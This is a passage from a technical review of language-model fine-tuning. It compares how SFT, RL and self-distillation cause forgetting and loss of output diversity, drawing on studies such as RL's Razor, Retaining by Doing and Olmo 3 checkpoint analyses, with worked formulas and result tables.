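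Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method had caused it. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the tuned one, KL(start‖tuned), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models (R² = 0.71). A developer could use the divergence to watch for forgetting during training without listing every ability the model might lose. There is no obvious reason why drift on chemistry questions should predict losses in coding, and the researchers say they do not have an explanation for the mechanism.

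### A small task with many right answers

RL on language models is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so the experiments used a miniature version called ParityMNIST. It is based on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, but the network only has to answer with any digit that is odd or even like the one shown. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. A three-layer network was pretrained on 500 of these images and 500 images of clothing, then fine-tuned on the digits alone. The experiments tracked how well it still recognised the clothing.

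One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 at random and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity. At the same accuracy, the two SFT versions forgot different amounts, and RL forgot less than either. But when forgetting was plotted against KL(start‖tuned), all the runs fell on one curve, with an R² of 0.96. Measures of weight change had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58. KL(tuned‖start) reached 0.93, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction of KL divergence over the other.

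If drift determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its labels require little drift. To test this, the researchers calculated the labelling that reaches full accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained network. It excludes the wrong digits and keeps the network's original relative odds among the right ones. Pretraining had used random digits of the right parity, so this labelling probably spread its answers over several digits, whereas the first SFT version used only one.

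SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of a network that had already gone through RL matched RL. This is the best evidence that the data matters, because the SFT runs differed only in their labels. But the network had only ten possible outputs, and nobody can calculate the equivalent labels for a chemistry explanation.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a question has two equally correct answers, A and B. The starting model gives A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.01 and wrong answers with probability 0.39. RL trains on the model's own samples, so 1,000 attempts produce A about 600 times and B about 10 times. Both answers receive the full reward, but nearly all the reinforcement goes to A. If a developer instead runs SFT on demonstrations of B, every update pushes the model towards an answer it would have written only 1% of the time.

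| Model | A | B | Wrong answers | KL(tuned‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Closest fully correct model | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.49 nats |
| After SFT on A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 nats |
| After SFT on B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.61 nats |

All three tuned models get full marks, but the last has moved about nine times as far. To see why the second row is the closest, take any distribution q that gives only correct answers, and let p be the starting model. The divergence splits into two parts:

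$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\bigr) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

The first part is zero only when q keeps the starting model's odds between A and B. The second part is the same for every q, here −log 0.61, or 0.49 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues had noted that without a penalty, any way of dividing the probability among the top-scoring answers is equally good. The new theorem shows that the starting model determines which division RL reaches. This solution is also the starting model's distribution conditioned on the answer being right, as the RLHF conditioning hypothesis would predict.

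The proof assumes that the set of distributions the model can represent has a particular mathematical shape, which is generally not true of neural networks. It also concerns KL(tuned‖start), while the forgetting law uses KL(start‖tuned). In practice, RL may well drop B almost entirely, since A gets about 60 times as much reinforcement. The model would then be 0.51 nats from the start, barely further than the minimum, so keeping KL(tuned‖start) small does little to protect rare correct answers.

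RL also differs from SFT in that it makes wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. One sampled fresh answers from the model and trained only on the correct ones, and it behaved like GRPO. Another, SimPO, contrasted right and wrong answers that both came from outside the model, and it behaved like ordinary SFT. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own samples, not from training against wrong answers.

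*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the damage to "confident conflicts", where the model gives one token a very high probability but the training example has another. These conflicts are common in outside data but rare in a model's own samples, and they require large updates. Leaving the conflicting tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

The effect of outside data can also depend on the model being trained. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own outputs were presumably closer to the examples.

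### How recent the model's outputs must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, using four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were instruction following (IFEval), multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained each model on one task and tested it on the others, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. SFT trained on correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B, and RL used GRPO with a small KL penalty. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the rest, in percentage points, with a negative loss meaning an improvement.

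| Trained task (gain / loss) | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, RL | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. So RL's low forgetting doesn't mainly depend on a developer deliberately restraining the model.

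They used a simulation to explain why RL forgets less than SFT, even though the two training objectives suggest the opposite. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the data. RL minimises the divergence in the other direction, which lets a model concentrate on one good region and ignore the others. The simulation used bell curves, with an "old" peak for existing knowledge and a "new" peak for the task. When the model had a single peak, SFT did forget slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak against 0.70 for RL. When the model began with two peaks, RL moved the spare one onto the new task and left the old one mostly unchanged, while SFT took probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. They think the second case is closer to reality because a pretrained model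 has many modes of behaviour. RL also began to forget when the new task lay far from both of the model's peaks.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result in a similar two-peak model. With SFT on new data alone, the best solution gives the old peak no weight. If a fraction of the training data comes from the old peak, that peak gets exactly that fraction of the weight. But these simulations make old and new behaviour compete for the same probability. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so learning Countdown takes no probability directly from its answers about history. The interference has to come through shared parameters, which the simulations don't include.

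Chen, Razin and colleagues also tested the forgetting law on their two smallest models. RL produced much less drift and forgetting than SFT, as the law predicts, but the correlation between the two measures over all the runs was only 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. Part of the weakness comes from pooling the tasks. SFT on Countdown produced divergences of roughly 800 to 1,250, compared with at most 61 on the other tasks, without a matching increase in forgetting. Within each task, the correlations are about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for the other two, but each is based on six runs and depends heavily on RL being low on both measures. Among the SFT runs, models that drifted more sometimes forgot less. One Llama model drifted by 39 on MMLU and lost 34.6 points elsewhere, while another drifted by 48 and lost 28.9.

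The Llama model that drifted less was trained on its own answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them for two epochs. This caused severe forgetting, even though the starting model's correct answers should in theory be ideal training data, because they follow exactly the distribution that reaches full accuracy with the least drift.

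*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, suggests why. The company's researchers ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using the model's own unfiltered samples, and the model got worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate. The samples match the model on average, but each small batch differs a little by chance. Training on the first batch therefore changes the model slightly, and the remaining samples then come from an earlier version of it, so a fixed set becomes more off-policy as training continues.

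If so, fresh samples should help. *Retaining by Doing* includes a version of SFT in which the model generates new responses at the start of each epoch and trains for as many rounds as it needs to match SFT on the outside data. This took more rounds, but the model forgot little or nothing. The result is the most direct support for the claim that a longer run on a model's own outputs can do less damage than a shorter run on another model's, though the comparison measured forgetting, not drift.

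### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

RL needs a reward, but for many tasks a developer has only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method that uses such examples while training on the model's own outputs. SDFT relies on a model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt.

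The same model plays two parts. The student sees only the question x and writes an answer. The teacher sees the question together with a demonstration c, and a request to answer in its own way. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher supplies the probabilities it would give to the next token, and training moves the student towards them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x, c)\bigr)$$

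where π_θ is the student and π(·|x, c) is the teacher. In practice, they reversed the direction of the KL divergence because that worked better, and they let the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

The method depends on the teacher being both good at the task and close to the starting model. On the tool task, Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time when given a demonstration. The perfect score is unsurprising because the model had seen the answer, but its reasoning was also valid in all 50 responses the researchers read. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the starting model, while a model trained with SFT on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. This comparison doesn't include the trained student, so it shows only that the student's target was close to the starting model.

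Models trained with SDFT learned the tool, chemistry and medical tasks better than those trained with SFT, and without a significant loss of earlier abilities. When one model was trained on all three tasks in turn, it kept each skill with SDFT but lost the earlier ones with SFT. SDFT also taught new facts more effectively. After training on natural disasters from 2025, which the model had never read about, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly with SDFT and 80% with SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

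Copying training data can damage a model's existing abilities, as happened with the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B. Its medical training data contained answers without reasoning. SFT on these answers shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, its responses were still about 4,200 tokens long and its accuracy rose to 43.7%, presumably because the teacher still reasoned at length.

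SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT with a 3B model, which learned too little from the examples in its prompt, and it struggled to teach step-by-step reasoning to a model that didn't already do it. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss fixed this.

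On-policy data isn't enough, because the training target matters too. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, a related method whose teacher sees extra information such as a correct solution. They trained a model with SDPO on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and by the end its tool-use score had fallen from 48.9% to 9.9%. A model trained on the same sequence with GRPO finished above its starting point in every category. The example with answers A and B suggests the reason. If the solution in the teacher's prompt is B, the teacher will favour B even when the student has written A, and the student has to change more than it would to settle on A. Wang and colleagues prove that such a teacher causes more drift than necessary unless it agrees with the closest successful model at every step.

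### Small drift without small training

People who hold this view agree with advocates of light fine-tuning that drift should be small, but disagree about how to keep it small. LIMA used only 1,000 examples, but people wrote most of them, and the model trained on them for several epochs. On this view, such data is risky, and using fewer examples limits the damage only by limiting how much the model learns. Proponents think a developer who wants a more skilled model should generate more of the model's own responses to train on instead of stopping early.

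The advice is harder to follow at the beginning of post-training. The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, and the main SDFT tests, all started from assistants, so they measured drift from a model that had already moved away from its base. RL can reinforce only what a model sometimes does, and a base model may rarely produce a good assistant's reply, so some outside examples are probably necessary first. At that stage, the two camps may recommend much the same thing. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that mild SFT worked well when the data was close to what the model would have written, while aggressive SFT could worsen performance even on the task it was meant to teach.

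On-policy training conflicts more sharply with the safety argument for staying close to the base model. It uses text that the model wrote itself, which Hubinger and colleagues feared could teach it to predict AI systems. Such training may keep the probabilities close to the base model's while changing what the model is predicting, and KL divergence would not reveal that change.

Researchers also dispute the claim that on-policy data is the key to low forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that carefully tuned SFT can rival SDFT, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that the learning rate mattered more than where the responses came from.

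## Does more fine-tuning reduce the variety of outputs?

Fine-tuned models usually produce much less varied outputs than their base models, but some kinds of fine-tuning increase variety. This evidence gives some support both to advocates of light fine-tuning, who expect extra training to reduce variety, and to people who think the data matters more, who expect the loss to depend on whose responses the model learns to write.

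### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released the model after every stage of post-training. All 13 come from one base model, which the developers trained further along three routes. The Think route produces a reasoning model, beginning with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route produces an ordinary assistant and uses about 2.2 million SFT examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Both routes continue with DPO and then RL. The RL-Zero route applies RL directly to the base model.

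The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, code and questions on contested topics. The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

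Sixteen responses from the base model had about as much variety in content as 3.4 completely different ones, and sixteen from the finished Think or Instruct model had about as much as 1.8. The finished models' vocabulary was at least as varied as the base model's, so they were using different words to express much the same content. On contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Its responses still contradicted one another quite often, but Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether that reflects a range of opinions or incoherence.

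The two routes in the SFT column used nearly equal amounts of data, one narrow and one broad, but they had different starting points. SFT for the Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. This second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data probably explains the recovery, but retraining an already narrowed model might also have this effect, and their comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the model's outputs were more varied after about 4.5 million SFT examples than after 2.3 million, so more SFT doesn't always reduce variety. The results don't show what a small amount of SFT would have done, because the checkpoints come only from the ends of stages.

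The RL-Zero result is only weak evidence for skipping SFT, because those models had gained little ability. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly on the first try, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. It isn't surprising that they also kept most of the base model's variety. The reward made some difference too. A model trained with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of that variety, and one rewarded when its programs passed tests kept 88%.

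Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think model's answers were less varied because it writes out its reasoning first. When they made it skip the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but the final answers became no more varied, apart from small increases on stories and instruction following. The loss of variety was in the model's weights rather than its output format.

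The measured losses in variety are probably smaller than they would be in ordinary use, because every model was sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0.

### Losing mistakes or losing ideas

Some of the variety that fine-tuning removes is undesirable. Suppose a base model answers a question 16 times, giving 8 correct answers and 8 different wrong ones. If fine-tuning removes the wrong answers, the responses become more alike and the model improves.

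Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all responses and then among correct responses only, on six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, 83% of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only correct responses. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming tasks), and under 10% on HumanEval. The HumanEval models had therefore mostly lost variety among their incorrect responses.

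Variety among correct answers is useful when a developer samples many answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, but the Think model had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning, which both scored about 49% on a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

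For stories, the effective number of different responses fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini preferred single stories from the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's over 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons. Each comparison used only one story per model, so it could not show that the preferred model would produce much the same story again. The fine-tuned model is the obvious choice for a reader who wants one good story, but less clearly so for a novelist looking for 16 different ideas.

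### When more data adds variety

Less variety than the base model is not necessarily too little. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with the people it is supposed to imitate. Their measure starts from the collision probability C, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. If p is the distribution of the people's answers and q is the model's, the collision ratio is

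$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)} = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's outputs are as varied as those of the people it is meant to match. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than they do, and a ratio below 1 means its outputs are more varied than theirs.

If people choose three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 0.66/0.38, or about 1.74. A model that gave each answer a third of the probability would have a ratio of 0.88. A model that gave the answers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would have a ratio of 1 despite swapping the most and least popular answers, so a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model's probabilities match people's.

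As with two models, the gap between the people's collision probability and the model's can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof treats two responses as a single draw, which doubles the divergence. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the difference in the probability of any event, such as a match, to the square root of half the doubled divergence, which is the square root of the divergence for one response.

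SFT reduces the divergence between the model's distribution and that of the training data, so with enough data and successful training, the model's variety must approach that of the data, whether it started higher or lower.

With too little data, it can miss in either direction. Suppose people answer a question "yes" and "no" equally often, which gives a collision probability of 0.5. A developer trains two copies of a model on small samples, and one copy learns to say "yes" 70% of the time and the other 30%. They are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58. Random error of this kind always makes models less varied. A systematic error can do the opposite. If 90% of people say "yes" and the model starts at 50%, it is too varied until it learns better. For the expected ratio over many training runs, the two kinds of error combine as

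$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\,V + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b\,\right]$$

where V is the variance between runs and b is the average error in the probability of each answer. V and ‖b‖² can't be negative, but 2p·b can, when the model gives too little probability to the popular answers. For the two copies of the yes-or-no model, V is 0.08 and b is zero, so R is 1.16.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this by using LoRA to fine-tune four small assistant models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the listed answers to a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

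Fine-tuning on the smallest datasets sometimes moved a model further from the right level of variety, so light training is not always the cautious choice. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to that level, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before more data brought it back down.

They also fine-tuned the same models on people's solutions to programming problems, and measured how similar two programs were by counting the edits needed to turn one's structure into the other's. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human programmers', and the Gemma models' were less varied. The median ratios between model and human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training on the full dataset moved all four models' ratios towards 1.

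### How both results can be right

The Olmo and survey results are consistent if SFT moves a model towards the amount of variety in its training data. The survey data had many people answering the same question, so a model had to learn how much they disagreed to fit it well. The Think data came from two models whose solutions were probably similar, so a model that learned to imitate them faithfully would produce less varied outputs. The Think model might even have a collision ratio near 1 when measured against those two models.

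Skobelev and colleagues also started with different models: assistants, most of which were already too uniform. They showed that SFT can restore variety, but not that a developer can turn a base model into an assistant without losing any. Picking from a list of answers is also much simpler than writing a story. Many SFT datasets, like LIMA's, have only one response per prompt, so the model isn't trained on the range of good responses to the same prompt.

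The guarantee for SFT also doesn't cover the later stages, DPO and RL, which favour responses that people or graders prefer and don't train the model to match the spread of a population. On the Instruct route, those stages removed another 28 points of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues recommend SFT data from more sources, but note that both routes ended at similar levels of diversity. Better SFT data may only delay the loss if the rest of post-training stays the same.

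### Training for longer

Making more passes over the same fine-tuning data can reduce the variety of outputs. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested the small models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B throughout ten epochs of SFT on 30,000 mathematics examples. Accuracy on the first try (pass@1) kept rising, but the chance of solving a problem within 4 or 32 tries peaked much earlier and then fell. By the end, Gemma put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem, including the order of the arithmetic.

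Pass@k can get worse without any change in pass@1. For example, a model might solve each of two problems half the time early in training, but later always solve one and never the other.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 99.998% |
| Late model | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The late model has settled on one answer to each problem, and it happens to be right about one of them. Dang and colleagues express this as a limit on average pass@k:

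$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \left(\mathbb{E}[1-p]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)\right)^{k/2}$$

where p is the chance of solving a given problem on one try and the averages run over all problems. The average error is 0.5 for both models in the table, but the variance is 0 for the early one and 0.25 for the late one. At k = 2, the formula gives exactly 75% and 50%. In their experiments, SFT lowered the average error and raised the variance, and for large k the variance won.

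The obvious response is to stop early, when pass@k is at its highest, but that sacrifices pass@1. So does sampling at a higher temperature. Dang and colleagues found something better, which was to train for the full ten epochs and then average each weight with its value after the first epoch:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{late}}$$

Averaging the weights of an early checkpoint and the final one recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also raised pass@1. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model scored 5% to 7% higher than the fully trained one when a vote or a reward model was used to pick from many answers. It was also a better starting point for RL than either checkpoint alone.

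This gives some support to light fine-tuning, because the lightly trained checkpoint clearly had something the later one lacked. But using that checkpoint alone was not the best option. The effect was also weaker in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. During five epochs of fine-tuning on 114,000 reasoning examples, its pass@16 and pass@32 never fell, although their growth slowed earlier than that of pass@1.

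Much of the loss seems to come from repetition. With two ordinary samples, the best Gemma checkpoint solved 57% of GSM8K problems. Taking its two most probable answers instead would have solved 76%. Often the model gave the right answer a fairly high probability, but its second sample repeated a wrong one.

### How much SFT to do before reinforcement learning

A model going into RL needs some variety in its outputs, because it learns by comparing its own attempts. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a Qwen model to navigate simulated apps by clicking icons. Different versions of the model received between one and five epochs of SFT, followed by the same RL. The version with one epoch began RL with a lower reward, but it learned faster and ended with the highest reward.

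Skipping SFT altogether can sharply lower a model's scores on some tests. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B with no SFT first. After 400 steps, its scores on three sets of competition mathematics had risen by only 1 to 5 points. Its score had fallen from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety test and from 33.9 to 15.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

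Researchers looked for the best moment to switch from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to reinforcement learning (RL), using a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. Jack, queen and king each count as 10 in training. To see whether the model had learned arithmetic or just the training rules, they tested it with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. A Llama model did best on the changed rules early in SFT, then got worse on them even as it improved on the original ones. RL recovered some of the lost performance, but only if it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200.

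The same held for Qwen2.5-7B. Before RL, checkpoints 800 and 1,500 both solved 14.1% of problems under the changed rules. RL raised this to 19.7% when started from checkpoint 800 but lowered it to 7.7% when started from checkpoint 1,500.

Jin and colleagues attribute this to RL's need for a mix of successes and failures. GRPO, for example, gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. In a group of eight, this happens less than 1% of the time if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but 85% of the time if the chance is 98% or 2%. Too little SFT and too much SFT can therefore both deprive RL of useful comparisons.

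For the Llama model, they estimate that RL worked when SFT had reached roughly 40% to 80% accuracy on the original rules. Qwen was within that range at checkpoint 1,500, with 61% accuracy, but RL still made it worse under the changed rules. The 61% might be an average of some problems that the model nearly always solved and others that it almost never did, as in the two-problem example. If so, the average success rate is a poor guide to when to stop SFT, and developers should look at how success varies from problem to problem.

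### Loss functions that protect variety

Standard SFT keeps raising the probability of the token in the training example toward 1, even where several other words would do. Several groups have changed the loss to prevent this, so that developers can train as long as they need to while losing less variety.

Game-theoretic entropy maximization (GEM) calculates the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. At one setting, sharpening squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives the training token 0.8 and one alternative 0.2, the sharpened values are 0.94 and 0.06. Standard SFT would push the training token's logit up with a strength of 0.2, while GEM uses a strength of 0.06. Training therefore almost stops while the alternative still has a 20% chance.

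Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proved that GEM amounts to this calculation and built on it with a loss called TOFU. TOFU also gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well and the most weight to fairly unlikely ones, so that rarer phrasings in the data have more influence. They fine-tuned several models on Alpaca's instruction data. The table shows results on short writing and instruction-following prompts for the three models that had received only pretraining before this. The first number in each cell measures how much the wording of different responses overlaps, from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning more variety. The second is a language model's rating of quality out of 5.

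| Model | Base | Standard SFT | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 / 3.8 | 44.5 / 4.2 | 27.7 / 4.1 | 21.2 / 4.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.9 / 3.8 | 45.0 / 4.3 | 27.0 / 4.1 | 21.3 / 4.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 / 2.6 | 35.9 / 3.8 | 17.6 / 3.5 | 16.1 / 3.5 |

Both losses avoided well over half of the increase in overlap on Pythia and about half or more on the other two, with a small drop in quality. The trade-off was steeper in mathematics. With TOFU, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced a correct answer to 88.0% of GSM8K problems within its allotted samples, up from 81.7% with standard SFT. But the share of individual answers that were correct fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, so TOFU is the better choice here only for someone who can check the answers.

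*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits how fast a model can change by comparing it during training with a recent copy of itself. Once a training token is 28% more likely than it was under the copy, the loss stops raising its probability. The copy is updated as training continues, so the model can still change a lot in small steps. Over about ten epochs of mathematics training, entropy dropped after every epoch with standard SFT but stayed fairly steady with proximal SFT. Before RL, the proximal version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was slightly worse at mathematics than the standard version, averaging 47.0% against 48.0%, but after RL it was slightly better, at 53.3% against 52.4%.

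*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model assigned to that token before SFT began, so tokens that were unlikely under the starting model have little effect. Earlier methods took these weights from the model as it trained, which created a feedback loop. A token that began with a high probability received a large weight, which raised its probability and so its weight, while unlikely tokens had less and less effect. Switching to fixed weights from the starting model raised pass@16 by 14.76 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The token weights were noticeably less useful when the starting model had first been fine-tuned on just 2,000 examples.

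TOFU and PriFT seem to conflict, because TOFU increases the influence of fairly unlikely tokens and PriFT reduces it. The reported gains don't show which is better, because they are measured against different baselines. TOFU's gain is over standard SFT, while the 14.76-point gain is over a method with the feedback loop, which may itself be worse for variety than standard SFT. Both methods avoid reinforcing tokens further just because training has already made them likely.

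### Why a KL penalty is not enough

A developer might try to protect variety more simply by penalising drift from a model whose outputs are already varied. In theory, responses with equal rewards then keep their original relative odds, but reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score.

Suppose the reference model writes two good stories with probability 0.5 each, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With β at 0.02, the factor exp(r/β) makes the odds in favor of the higher-scoring story e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The chance that two samples match rises from 50% to 99%, although the KL divergence from the reference is only 0.65 nats. This concentration is the optimum of the training objective rather than a failure of training. According to Skobelev and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues showed in 2026 that many common combinations of rewards and penalties have similarly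 concentrated solutions, whichever direction of KL divergence the penalty uses.

Rewarding good answers equally doesn't guarantee variety. Dang and colleagues analysed a simple case with several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a penalty, an answer that happens to come up more often gets more reinforcement, so it comes up more often still, until it takes all the probability. With a penalty, the good answers keep their original proportions, so RL can't restore any variety among them that SFT has removed.

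Dang and colleagues' result without a penalty is more pessimistic than Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that RL ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model. The difference probably arises because Dang and colleagues account for the randomness of individual samples, which also affects real training runs.

The KL penalty in RL usually keeps the model close to its state after SFT, so it can preserve narrowing that has already happened. The outputs of Olmo 3's Think model became slightly more varied after RL with no KL penalty. When Zhu and colleagues added a KL penalty to the standard SFT loss, entropy still dropped after each epoch.

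### What pass@k can miss

Developers often use pass@k at large values of k to check that training hasn't reduced the variety of a model's outputs. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) warn in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that the score can stay high even when variety has changed. For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the chance that one sample is correct. A model that solves a problem by two methods, each 30% of the time, has the same pass@k as one that uses a single method 60% of the time.

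To show that this happens in practice, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers, and separately by fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct solution to each problem.

| Measure on GSM8K | GRPO | Own shortest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of different answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Variety of wording among correct solutions | 0.436 | 0.512 |
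| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

GRPO reduced the number of different answers and the other method increased it in all three runs of each, yet the two methods' pass@8 and pass@32 scores were not distinguishable. Most of the difference in the number of answers arose because GRPO made fewer mistakes and so had fewer wrong answers to vary. The 15% gap among correct solutions is better evidence of a difference in variety, and it remained after Rath and colleagues cut all the solutions to the same length. However, the experiment used one small model and 100 test problems, and other researchers have found that GRPO raises entropy in larger reasoning models. The result is therefore more useful as a warning that pass@k can miss differences in variety than as evidence about GRPO.

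Olmo 3 again shows, on a larger scale, that pass@k can miss a loss of diversity. The base, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models all solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 tries, even though SFT had left the Think model with only 36% of the base model's semantic diversity on that test. A model's outputs have probably become less varied when pass@k falls while pass@1 rises, as in the experiments by Dang and colleagues, but they may also have become less varied when pass@k stays steady.

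### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies starts from a base model and varies the amount of fine-tuning and the variety of the data independently. An experiment that did so would need two datasets with the same prompts and several good responses to each, with the responses matched for quality and length across the datasets. A single model would write all the responses in one dataset, and a different person or model would write each response in the other.

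Researchers would then train copies of one base model on growing portions of each dataset, varying the number of epochs separately from the number of examples. At every checkpoint, they would measure semantic diversity among the good responses only, along with the collision ratio against responses held back from training. They would have to compare equally useful checkpoints, since a barely trained model's outputs may be varied mainly because they are often wrong. They should also test averages of early and late weights, in case long training followed by averaging beats stopping early.

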